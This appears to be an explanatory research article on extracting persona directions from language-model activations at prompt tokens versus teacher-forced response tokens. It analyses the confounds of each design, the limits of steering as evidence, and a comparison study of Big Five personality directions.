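# Reading persona directions from prompt tokens and from teacher-forced response tokens

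## Background: how a persona direction is read from a model

A persona direction, often called a persona vector in the literature, is a vector in a language model's activations that researchers use to represent a character trait or role, such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "reckless adviser". Activations are the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Researchers can measure how far the model's current activations lie along the direction, or push them further along it and see whether the text changes.

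Researchers usually obtain a persona direction by telling the model to behave in a certain way, recording its activations, and subtracting those recorded under the opposite instruction. They can record the activations while the model processes the instruction or a response. The two recordings may give different vectors, and neither is guaranteed to isolate the trait.

### Tokens, layers and the chat transcript

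A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers at each position. A persona direction for that model is also a list of 5,120 numbers, and each layer has its own direction.

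Token positions share information through attention, a step inside each layer. In chat models, attention brings information to a token only from the tokens before it, so the activations at an instruction's tokens cannot depend on the response that comes later. The activations at a response's tokens can depend on the instruction, the question and the response so far.

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, with special markers between the parts. The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's instructions. It is also where researchers usually put the role instruction, the text that tells the model what character or trait to show. The user's question follows, and then the response.

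The last prompt token is the token immediately before the response, and it is rarely a content word. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes it as often the end-of-turn or assistant marker. In the Qwen3 chat format that *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, with visible reasoning switched off, an empty "thinking" block follows the assistant marker, so the last prompt token is part of the whitespace after that block. Researchers are interested in this position because the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet generated any of the response.

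A prompt-token reading either averages activations over the prompt's tokens or takes the activation at the last one. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) takes the last-token activation from prompts that describe, for example, an outgoing and energetic person, so computing the vector requires no response. A response-token reading averages activations over the response's tokens.

### The standard procedure

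Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that a language model can play many characters because it first learns to predict text, including what different characters would say, and that later training teaches it one character in particular, the helpful AI assistant. A role instruction is a request for the model to play a different character.

Most recent work on persona directions follows a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) applies it to writing and grading short school answers, and shows the steps clearly.

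The method starts with opposing role instructions. It covers seven traits, each paired with an opposite: evil and good, apathetic and empathetic, hallucinating and factual, humorous and serious, impolite and polite, optimistic and pessimistic, sycophantic and candid. Each trait and each opposite has five differently worded instructions, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. One instruction for evil is to give responses that "demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering."

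Other groups draw the contrast differently. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) contrast a role, "Respond like a strategic planner", with a prohibition, "Do not plan or outline". *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) works with base models, which have not been trained to follow chat instructions. It replaces the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, malicious in one version and ethical in the other, and has the model continue a text about him.

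The method also uses questions whose answers can show the trait. Wu and Henriksson use 20 per trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, use 40, including one that asks how the model would support a close friend who has unexpectedly lost a job. The model answers every question under every instruction, so the five pairs of instructions and 40 questions in *Neural Transparency* produce 400 responses per trait.

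A second language model then scores the responses. Wu and Henriksson keep a response only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 points out of 100 for trait expression and at least 50 for coherence. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, keep a pair only if the response under the positive instruction scores 50 or more for the trait and the response under the negative instruction scores below 50. The filter removes refusals and weak attempts, which would blur the average. But every response left on the "evil" side then comes from a run in which the model followed its instruction, so the trait always appears together with obedience there.

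What remains is a subtraction, the difference of means. At each layer $\ell$,

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{j \in D^-} h_\ell^{(j)}$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the sets of examples that passed the filter under the positive and the negative instructions, and $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation for example $i$. The formula leaves open which tokens $h$ comes from. Wu and Henriksson compute three versions, one from the average over the prompt tokens, one from the last prompt token and one from the average over the response tokens, but they report experiments only with the response average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also uses response averages, for 53 traits.

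Lu and colleagues adapted the method to 275 roles that have no natural opposite, such as *gamer* and *oracle*. They generated 1,200 responses per role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge sorted the responses into three groups: the model fully plays the role, it shows some attributes of the role but still identifies as an AI, or it does not play the role. They averaged the first two groups separately, so one role could yield two vectors.

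Researchers put the finished direction to two uses. In steering, they add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ should bring out the trait and a negative one its opposite. Wu and Henriksson set $\alpha$ to 2 or -2 and steer at one layer near the middle of each model. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B along an altruism direction in the dictator game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give away. The average gift rose from $15 without steering to as much as $55 with a coefficient of 3. This result is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what else the direction represents.

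The other use is projection, which measures how far an activation $a$ extends along the direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Computing a score also requires choosing tokens, and they don't have to be the ones used to build the vector. Karny and colleagues build their vectors from response tokens but compute the score at the last token of the system prompt, because their tool has to predict a chatbot's personality before anyone talks to it. Herrmann and colleagues compute a score at every generated token to track a trait through a long answer. The positions can also differ in steering, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the position where a direction is extracted and the position where it is added.

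### Three designs called teacher forcing

Under teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the response, and the model processes it token by token instead of sampling its own. The term does not specify who wrote the response or which instruction precedes it, and papers on persona directions use it for three different designs.

For example, the trait could be cruelty and the question could be Karny and colleagues' about the friend who lost a job. A model told to be cruel might answer that the friend probably deserved it. The same model might offer to come round that evening if told to be kind, and might suggest asking the friend what would help if given no role instruction.

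| Design | First pass | Second pass | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-response replay | Cruel instruction, then the cruel answer | Kind instruction, then the kind answer | Instruction and response |
| Shared-response reading | Cruel instruction, then the neutral answer | Kind instruction, then the same neutral answer | Instruction only |
| Written-response contrast | No role instruction, then the cruel answer | No role instruction, then the kind answer | Response only |

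**Own-response replay** is part of the standard procedure. Sun and Zhang generate responses to 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, then run the model over each response in what they call "teacher-forcing mode" and average over the response tokens. They do not specify in their description of the method whether the prefix stays in front of the response during this second run. Wu and Henriksson evidently do keep the instruction, since without it both sides of the comparison in their prompt-average version would contain much the same questions.

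Replaying a response with its whole prompt in place gives the same activations as recording them during generation, apart from rounding, because the model processes the same tokens in the same order. Karny and colleagues skip the replay and store the activations as the model writes.

**Shared-response reading** is the method Nadaf calls contrastive teacher forcing. The model writes a response under a neutral system prompt that asks for a direct and concise answer and names no speaker. It then processes that response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as a writer of dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as a writer of careful and helpful guidance. Nadaf uses a hash of the token list to confirm that the response is identical in both passes, then averages the activations over the response tokens in each pass and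 subtracts one average from the other.

The response is the same under both system prompts, so its content cannot cause the difference in activations. Nadaf cautions that the prompts are still different strings and can differ in length, and that a difference in activations does not show that the model would act on the description.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) used this design before it had its current name. It placed the same output after an experimental prompt and a reference prompt, and collected activations at each token of the response.

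**Written-response contrast** holds the prompt fixed and changes the answer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) append the letter "A" or "B" to a multiple-choice question, so that one version ends with the answer showing the behaviour and the other with the answer showing its opposite. They take the activation at the letter. They argue that if only the answer varies, everything else about the prompt cancels out in the subtraction. However, they also found that activations always separate by letter, whether or not they separate by behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) appends complete answers in the model's own chat format.

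Researchers can also combine these elements. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods. One appends answers to a fixed prompt, another reads the last prompt token under opposed instructions or examples, and the third pairs each instruction with the answer that fits it. In the third method, the instruction and the answer both differ, as in own-response replay, but the answer comes from a dataset rather than from the model.

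### The trait and the act of following a role

A model that has been told to be cruel, and is being cruel, differs in at least two ways from one that has been told to be kind. Its activations may represent cruelty, and they may also represent the fact that it is following an instruction to play a role. The trait component of a persona direction is the part that corresponds to the disposition itself, however it came about. The role-following component is the part that corresponds to following an instruction to play a role, whatever the role. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a single vector, which doesn't separate the two components.

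*Representation Engineering* (2023) makes a related distinction between concepts, such as truthfulness or morality, and functions, which are processes the model carries out, such as instruction-following. By default, it looks for concepts at the last token of a prompt that asks about them, and for functions at the response tokens, on the grounds that the model has to engage the function each time it produces a token. By that reasoning, role-following should appear at response tokens, so reading from the response instead of the prompt does not by itself exclude it.

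With opposed instructions, the model follows an instruction in both conditions, but this controls for role-play only to the extent that the two instructions demand equal amounts of it, and often they do not. A request to be kind and helpful asks an AI assistant for more or less what it does anyway. Sun and Zhang's data show a similar imbalance in the opposite direction. With no prefix, their model's altruism ratings and projections were close to those under the selfish prefixes, and only the altruistic prefixes moved it far from its default. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness and altruism may not be opposite ends of a single line. In either case, the subtraction compares a model that has changed its behaviour with one that has hardly changed.

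Some direct evidence also points to a component that many roles share. Lu and colleagues took the average activation of the default assistant and subtracted the average over all the roles that their models fully played. Averaging over hundreds of different characters should remove most of what is particular to any of them. When they steered models away from the assistant end of this axis, the models took on roles completely more readily. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style of writing, so the axis probably represents some shared manner of speech as well as role-following.

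The difference can include style and other unintended features. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, overlapping vocabulary, answer format and task framing as unintended ways two sets of prompts tend to differ.

This mixture matters for monitoring. If a direction mostly captures role-following, the projection onto it would rise when a user asks the model to play a saint. The projection could also stay flat in a model that fine-tuning had made cruel, if the prompt contained no role instruction.

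## What each reading can and cannot separate

A difference of means keeps only what differs between its two conditions. If both sets of activations come from the same questions, in the same chat format and at the same layer, most of what the questions and the format contribute drops out. The remainder is a sum of four vectors:

$$\Delta = w + r + t + x$$

Here $w$ is the wording of the instruction (its vocabulary, length and subject matter), $r$ is the role-following component, $t$ is the trait component, and $x$ is the text of the response, including its style. The equation does not assume that a model stores these four separately.

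Averaging over many questions and phrasings shrinks accidental differences, such as one instruction mentioning a dog, but not systematic ones. If every instruction for cruelty uses harsh words and every instruction for kindness uses gentle ones, the contrast between harsh and gentle words remains after averaging 400 responses.

### Which parts stay in each reading

An average over the prompt tokens includes the instruction's tokens, so the wording directly affects the average. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) use this reading. They present maths problems with and without an instruction, such as to respond only in Chinese, average the activations over all the input tokens, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then remove the direction the classifier used, train another classifier, and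 repeat until accuracy is about to fall to chance. This gives several directions per persona. But a classifier can succeed just by detecting the extra sentence, so repeating the step does not separate the instruction's wording from the trait.

Even the maths problem does not cancel exactly when one average is subtracted from the other. If the instruction has 20 tokens and the problem has 30, the problem's tokens make up 60% of the average with the instruction and all of the average without it.

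Malik and ElSherief show that their directions affect behaviour. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weakening the directions for an emoji-using persona cut the persona's score by 54%, and strengthening them raised it by 71%. However, they changed the prompt's activations while the instruction was still in the prompt, and erasing the model's record of the instruction's words would also weaken the persona.

The last prompt token is usually the same marker or whitespace in both conditions, so the token's identity cancels in the difference between them. The instruction's wording can affect this position only through attention, so $w$ should be smaller but not zero. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this position in prompts that begin "You are roleplaying as the following persona", and records one vector per persona after each of the model's 94 layers.

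At the last prompt token, no response exists yet, so strictly there is no $x$. But the model may already have determined part of its answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat-trained models largely fix the topic of an answer to an open-ended prompt before they produce its first token. A difference at the last prompt token can therefore include what the model is about to discuss.

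All four parts remain in own-response replay. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector belongs here if they kept their prefixes in front of the responses during the second run. If they dropped the prefixes, the design was a written-response contrast with answers the model wrote itself, and the instructions could influence the vector only through those answers.

Shared-response reading, as in Nadaf's experiment, removes $x$ exactly. Wording, role-following and trait can all still reach the response tokens through attention.

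A written-response contrast has the same prompt on both sides, so $w$ and $r$ cancel. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how personas affect safety, uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits. The sentences in each pair show high and low degrees of the trait but match in length, topic and grammatical structure. The procedure uses no role instruction and takes the activation at the last token of each sentence. The matching reduces $x$ but can't eliminate it, because the sentences need different words to show different levels of the trait. The trait part also has a slightly different meaning here, since it is what the model infers about the sentence's writer, which may differ from how the model itself is disposed to act.

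Some designs mix these elements. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the standard procedure, describes GLASS, a method for finding a vector for a person's writing style. GLASS takes the difference between two readings. For the first, the model reads examples of the person's earlier writing, a request, and the person's real answer, supplied by teacher forcing, while the researchers inject an extra vector for the person's general style. For the second, the model reads examples from other people and the same request, then writes its own answer. The researchers argue that the subtraction removes the content the two answers share and leaves the style. It also leaves the difference between the two sets of examples, the difference between human and model text, and any effect of the injected vector at the layer where they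 take the reading.

| Reading | Wording | Role-following, against no persona | Role-following, against an opposite followed equally | Trait | Response text | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens, averaged | Remains in full | Remains | Cancels | Remains | Absent | Malik and ElSherief |
| Last prompt token | Remains, through attention | Remains | Cancels | Remains | Absent, except for plans | *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* |
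| Own-response replay | Remains, through attention | Remains | Cancels | Remains | Remains | Sun and Zhang, if the prefix stayed |
| Shared-response reading | Remains, through attention | Remains | Cancels | Remains | Cancels | Nadaf |
| Written-response contrast | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Remains | Remains | Li and colleagues |
| Reference text against generated text | Remains, in the examples | No role instruction | No role instruction | Style remains | Remains | Chen and colleagues (GLASS) |

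### The comparison condition

The two role-following columns differ because the contents of a direction depend on what the researcher subtracts as well as on where the reading takes place. Let $f_+$ be how strongly the model follows the first instruction and $f_-$ how strongly it follows the second. The role-following part of the difference is then

$$r = (f_+ - f_-)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1. If the second prompt has no persona, $f_-$ is zero and all of the role-following remains. If the second prompt gives an opposed instruction and the model follows it just as strongly, none of it does.

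Some descriptions of the method do not treat the choice of negative examples as important. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, allows negative examples that are "either opposite to or independent of the target concept". Both kinds leave the trait in the difference, but only opposite examples can cancel role-following.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the uncancelled part is large. The default assistant lay almost at one end of the direction along which their role vectors varied most, at 3% of the range from the edge. On the next nine directions, it lay between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer edge. The main way roles differ from one another is therefore also roughly how they differ from the default assistant. Subtracting the default assistant from a role will probably give a result that has a lot in common with the vectors for many other roles.

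Opposed instructions can also reduce the wording part if their sentences are parallel. *PERSONA* (2026) gives a pair for the trait "consistent". One instruction asks for responses that prioritise traditional and established methods and avoid experimental ideas, and the other uses nearly the same sentence pattern to ask for innovative and novel approaches. The shared pattern cancels, but the contrast between "traditional" and "innovative" remains. It is hard to see how any pair could avoid this, since an instruction has to name the trait somehow.

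Sun and Zhang's steering results are another reason to doubt that opposed instructions require equal amounts of role-following. Subtracting their altruism vector had weaker and less regular effects than adding it, and at coefficients below -2 it even increased the amounts the model offered in two of their games.

Another option is to compare one role with other roles. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, uses "a thoughtful person" as the baseline for personas such as Karl Marx and Yoda. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* centres its persona vectors by subtracting their average from each one. Both comparisons remove much of what all roles have in common, but they also remove some of the trait if the other roles share it.

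### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the four parts lie along four axes at right angles to one another, and write each direction as (wording, role-following, trait, text). Its cosine with the trait axis is its trait coordinate divided by its length. A cosine of 1 means that the direction contains only the trait, and 0 means that it contains none of it. For a shared-response reading with coordinates (0.5, 1, 1.5, 0),

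$$\cos = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2 + 1.5^2 + 0^2}} \approx 0.80$$

| Invented reading | Coordinates against no persona | Cosine with trait | Cosine with role-following cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens, averaged | (5, 1, 1, 0) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Own-response replay | (0.5, 1, 2, 3) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Shared response | (0.5, 1, 1.5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Written responses | (0, 0, 2, 3) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

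Own-response replay has a larger trait coordinate than the shared response (2 against 1.5) but a lower cosine, because it also has a large text component. Opposed instructions barely help the averaged prompt reading, where wording outweighs everything else, but they help the shared-response reading a good deal because role-following was its largest remaining unwanted component.

The comparison condition can affect the cosine more than the token position does. If the role-following coordinate were 3 instead of 1, the shared-response cosine against no persona would be 0.44, lower than any response reading in the table. It would still be 0.95 if the comparison used opposed instructions that the model followed equally. Partial cancellation also helps, since the cosine in the original example would be 0.90 if the model followed the second instruction half as strongly as the first.

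The order of the readings depends on the numbers. If careful matching reduced the text coordinate of the written responses from 3 to 1, their cosine would rise to 0.89, higher than the cosine for the shared response with no persona on the other side. The last column also keeps the trait coordinate fixed, but a real instruction to be kind would probably push the trait the other way and make the trait part longer.

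Treating the directions for a trait, role-following and style as orthogonal is another simplification. Li and colleagues found that the directions for their five personality traits had an average pairwise cosine of 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.215 in Qwen3.5-9B. If traits overlap with one another, a trait may well overlap with role-following or style too.

### Agreement between readings

Researchers cannot compute these cosines for a real model, because they don't have the trait axis. They can compute the cosine between two readings. Suppose that directions $u$ and $v$ both contain the trait, and that whatever else is in $u$ is at right angles to whatever else is in $v$. Then

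$$\cos(u, v) = \cos(u, t)\,\cos(v, t)$$

In the invented example, the shared-response and written-response directions have only the trait in common, so their cosine with each other is the product of their cosines with the trait, 0.80 × 0.55, or about 0.44. This is far above 0.014, which is typical for two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A researcher who knew that both directions pointed towards the trait and that their unwanted parts were unrelated could conclude that each had a cosine of at least 0.44 with the trait, because no cosine is greater than 1.

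In the same example, own-response replay and written responses agree much more closely, with a cosine of 0.96, but their cosines with the trait are only 0.53 and 0.55. Most of their agreement comes from the response text they share. A high cosine between two readings with the same flaw is weaker evidence about the trait than a moderate cosine between readings with different flaws.

This reasoning fails if both readings contain something else that accompanies the trait. For example, descriptions of cruelty and cruel answers are both unpleasant, so a direction for unpleasantness could appear in both readings and be mistaken for the cruelty direction.

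In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues give a formal condition for avoiding this kind of confusion. They assume that activations are a linear function of concepts, so the difference between two texts' activations is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that changed. They prove that a method that explains each difference with as few changes as possible can recover the separate vectors, up to their order and scale, even if several unknown concepts change in every pair.

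One requirement is that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together change all the others. If two concepts always change together, no pair in the data can be used to tell them apart. This requirement is sufficient for their proof, and they note that a weaker one would also suffice.

The persona designs do not meet the requirement, even together, because each of them changes the trait. A researcher would also need pairs in which the trait stays the same. One pair could compare an unrelated role, such as a ship's cook, with no role. Another could compare two phrasings of one instruction, which would change only the wording. A third could compare two equally kind answers in different styles, which would change only the text.

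Role-following is harder to vary without changing the wording, because the wording assigns the role. One option is to compare runs in which the model followed a role instruction with runs in which it did not follow the same instruction, but the standard procedure filters out the failed runs.

### Where the parts do not simply add

So far each part has had the same size whatever the others were. For instructions and responses a researcher can test this by swapping them. Let $h(C, c)$ be the average activation over a cruel answer after a cruel instruction, and $h(K, k)$ the same for a kind answer after a kind instruction. Own-response replay gives the difference between them, and by simple algebra

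$$h(C,c) - h(K,k) = [h(C,k) - h(K,k)] + [h(K,c) - h(K,k)] + I$$

The first bracket is a shared-response reading that uses the kind answer. The second is a written-response contrast under the kind instruction. The last term, $I$, is the interaction, the part that the two separate effects don't explain. The invented example has an interaction because the trait coordinates of its shared and written readings add up to 3.5, while own-response replay has only 2. This could happen if a cruel answer made the trait so plain that the cruel instruction added little.

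Xu ran a similar test on personas and tasks in small chat models. It used four prompts, one with a baseline persona and task and the others with a new persona, a new task, or both. Xu added the separate effects of the new persona and the new task to the baseline activation, then replaced the combined prompt's real activation with this sum. Xu used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions for ten tokens moved from their original values. KL divergence is zero when the predictions are unchanged.

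The median at the last prompt token of Gemma-2-2B-IT was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Values were also low at the first two response tokens in the early and middle layers. Addition is therefore a good approximation near the start of the answer, if the layer is not too late.

That is only limited support for the four-part sum. Xu reports that under teacher forcing, drift increases in later response tokens, which make up most of a response average. Xu's persona effect also combines wording, role-following and trait, so the test cannot show whether these three add. The interaction was sometimes large even where the substitution hardly changed the model's predictions, so a sum that predicts the output well may still give the wrong direction.

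An instruction and a response can also fit each other well or badly. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write answers under eight personas and read every answer under each of the eight. The model's uncertainty about the next token, or entropy, was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

This is a problem for shared-response reading. A neutral answer probably fits a careful speaker better than a reckless one, so the difference between the two passes may include how surprising the answer is from each speaker. This surprise is neither the trait nor role-following, and none of the four parts covers it. It may be small in some models. In a related test, models read their own answers and other models' answers. The gap in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4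 nats (a unit of entropy) for models with about 70 billion.

Who wrote the text also affects the activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced the model's answers with those of a smaller model. The activation patterns that tracked surprise and entropy then lay in almost entirely different directions. GLASS contrasts a person's text with the model's own, so its vectors could contain both the person's style and the difference between text the model wrote and text it didn't.

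Written-response contrasts have a milder version of the same problem, because a chat model would seldom write the cruel answer but might well write something close to the kind one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models can tell text they produced from text someone else inserted into their responses. It warns that a model which refuses to continue a harmful answer may have recognised that the answer was not its own, or may simply be reacting to the harm.

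### Why steering does not settle the matter

Steering may not avoid these problems. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot show which direction represents a trait, because many directions produce the same behaviour. Even if adding a direction makes the model cruel, that direction may not be the one that represents cruelty.

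Their proof concerns small changes. A model's output is a list of logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations at one layer changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. Suppose that there is a direction $v_0$ to which the logits do not respond, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

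$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers the model exactly as $v$ does. The same holds for $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: the model's computation is smooth enough for the linear approximation, the prompts are varied enough for different degrees of the trait to produce different activations, and steering has some effect on the output. The proof also needs a direction such as $v_0$ to exist. Although $J$ is different for every prompt, the proof uses a single $v_0$ without showing that one direction can be inert for all prompts.

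The shape of $J$ also doesn't guarantee an inert direction, since a model has far more logits than activations at a position. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that most directions matter very little. They collected activations from 200 prompts and found that these varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. But this measures where activations vary, not which changes leave the output unaffected, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the two to be the same. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could reveal at most 200 directions.

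Their behavioural tests covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. They added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector, then used automatic classifiers to score the trait in text generated with and without it. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for the Llama model and 0.131 for the Qwen model, below the 0.2 they had set as negligible. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

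Similar trait scores do not mean identical outputs, however. For formality in the Qwen model, the steering vector moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding such a vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change about 1.41 times as long as adding the perpendicular one. If only length mattered, we would therefore expect a ratio near 0.71, and four of the five Qwen ratios were between 0.71 and 0.73.

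The experiments thus support a weaker claim than the proof does, that quite different vectors can receive similar scores on the tests researchers usually apply. So if a prompt-token direction and a response-token direction both make a model more cruel, this does not show whether they contain the same parts or which is closer to the trait.

Once a researcher has chosen the examples, tokens and layer, the difference of means is a single vector, so the result does not make the directions arbitrary. However, behaviour does not determine how to interpret that vector.

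Success at steering is poor evidence that a direction will work as a monitor. Suppose the wording axis in the invented example had no effect on the output. Adding the averaged prompt direction (5, 1, 1, 0), whose cosine with the trait is 0.19, would then have the same effect as adding (0, 1, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0.71. But the two would behave very differently as monitors, because a projection onto the first would respond mostly to the wording of the prompt.

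Steering can even have effects at odds with the name of the trait. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a conscientious and agreeable persona in two ways. When they used a system prompt, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of harmful requests. When they instead added the directions for the two traits from their matched sentences, the figure was 81.8%. The conscientiousness direction pointed partly away from the direction associated with refusing requests, which may explain some of the increase.

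Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that researchers need constraints beyond behavioural tests, and name sparsity and independence between factors as candidates. Joshi and colleagues' condition is one such constraint. It uses the activations and requires examples in which the concepts change in different combinations, so it does not depend on whether two vectors produce similar text.

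## Comparing directions read at different token positions

A few studies have extracted directions for the same trait from one model in several ways and measured the cosine similarities between them. The directions usually agree only in part, whereas they would point nearly the same way if activations at prompt and response tokens both represented the trait and little else. Token position is only one reason for the differences.

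Researchers can read persona directions at several positions within the prompt and the response. *Activation Extraction*, the documentation for a tool that computes persona vectors, lists eight positions, including the average over the system prompt, the last token of the question, the token just before the answer, and the average over the answer, which is the default. The tool needs only one question for the system-prompt readings, because those tokens come before the question.

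The last prompt token also differs between models because their chat formats put different numbers of special tokens around the user's text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this can change the best position for extraction. So a result about the last prompt token in one model may not carry over to another.

### Three positions in one model

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of token positions. It uses Llama 3.3 70B and the Big Five personality traits from psychology (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness).

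The researchers first had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. Each answer contained a rating and a short explanation. The ratings provided a score on every trait, and the explanations provided a description of the character. They then put the description in the system prompt, told the model to respond consistently with it, and asked ten questions. Some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, left room for personality, while others, such as one about the primary colours, left almost none.

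For each run, they recorded readings averaged over all input tokens, at the last input token, and averaged over the response tokens. The model wrote its own responses, so the response reading resembles own-response replay.

The characters have graded scores, so Frising and Balcells used linear regression instead of a difference of means. For each trait they grouped the characters by score, averaged the activations within each group, and fitted

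$$s_i \approx w \cdot a_i + b$$

where $s_i$ is a score, $a_i$ is the average activation of the characters with that score, and $b$ is a constant. The vector $w$ is the direction for the trait. They compared it with a direction from singular-value decomposition (SVD), a method that finds the direction along which activations vary most and makes no use of the trait scores.

The researchers describe the regression directions for the same trait as having "reasonable alignment" across the three positions. Directions for different traits overlapped little. The SVD directions from different positions were almost at right angles to each other and to the regression directions at the last token. These comparisons come from layer 18, and the researchers report the same pattern at other layers.

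### Why the two methods disagree

The regression has the same target, the trait score, at every position. SVD has no target, so it picks up whatever varies most, which can differ by position. This could be the vocabulary of the description that takes up most of the prompt in the prompt average, and it could be the topic or format of the answer in the response average.

Suppose the trait moves activations along the same axis at both positions, with a variance of 1. Suppose also that the length of the description moves the prompt average along a second axis, and the topic of the answer moves the response average along a third, each with a variance of 9. SVD would return the length axis for the prompt and the topic axis for the response. Their cosine would be 0, even though the trait moves both averages along the same axis. Regression would return the trait axis at both positions, as long as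 length and topic were unrelated to the score.

The near-zero cosines from SVD are therefore poor evidence that the model represents personality differently at different positions. Frising and Balcells also found that SVD directions for different traits tended to align, as we would expect if each had captured the same large source of variation.

The agreement between the regression directions also has weaknesses. Tony Soprano's description gives a rating and a reason for each of the 50 statements, beginning with "I am the life of the party". The wording of the prompt therefore follows the trait scores closely, and regression on those scores cannot separate the wording from the traits. The wording can affect all three readings.

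Role-following should be less of a problem here than when comparing a persona with no persona. Every character comes with the same instruction to respond consistently with a description, so most of the role-following component is the same for all 406 and cannot predict their scores. Some variation would remain if, for example, disagreeable characters required more acting than agreeable ones.

The regression's fit is also weak evidence. Each trait is scored from ten questionnaire items rated from 1 to 5, so it has at most 41 different scores. The regression therefore has at most 41 average activations to fit 8,192 weights, one for each dimension of the model's residual stream. Infinitely many directions can fit that few points perfectly, so the direction it finds depends on the fitting procedure.

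A test on new prompts provides better evidence. Frising and Balcells gave the model adjectives associated with the high or low end of each trait and projected the last-token activations onto the last-token directions. The projections separated the two groups of adjectives cleanly.

### Steering by position

For steering, they gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. They added a multiple of the extraversion direction at the last prompt token in every layer.

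The direction from the prompt average worked best, shifting the choices steadily from one end to the other. The direction from the response average shifted them more gradually but less reliably. With the direction from the last prompt token, the shares of extraverted and introverted statements stalled at about 60% and 40%. The SVD directions had no systematic effect.

The last-token directions detected personality well in the adjective test, but the one for extraversion steered poorly, even when the researchers added it at the same position they had read it from.

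The prompt average may have succeeded partly because of wording. Five of the ten statements came from the original questionnaire, whose statements also appear throughout the character descriptions. A direction that encoded the questionnaire's vocabulary could make the model favour those statements without making it more extraverted in general. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. Steering had little visible effect on answers to open-ended questions, and neither the prompt direction nor the response direction had any effect once the prompt described an extraverted character. Frising and Balcells suggest instead that personality may be hard to see in short open-ended answers, and that context can override steering.

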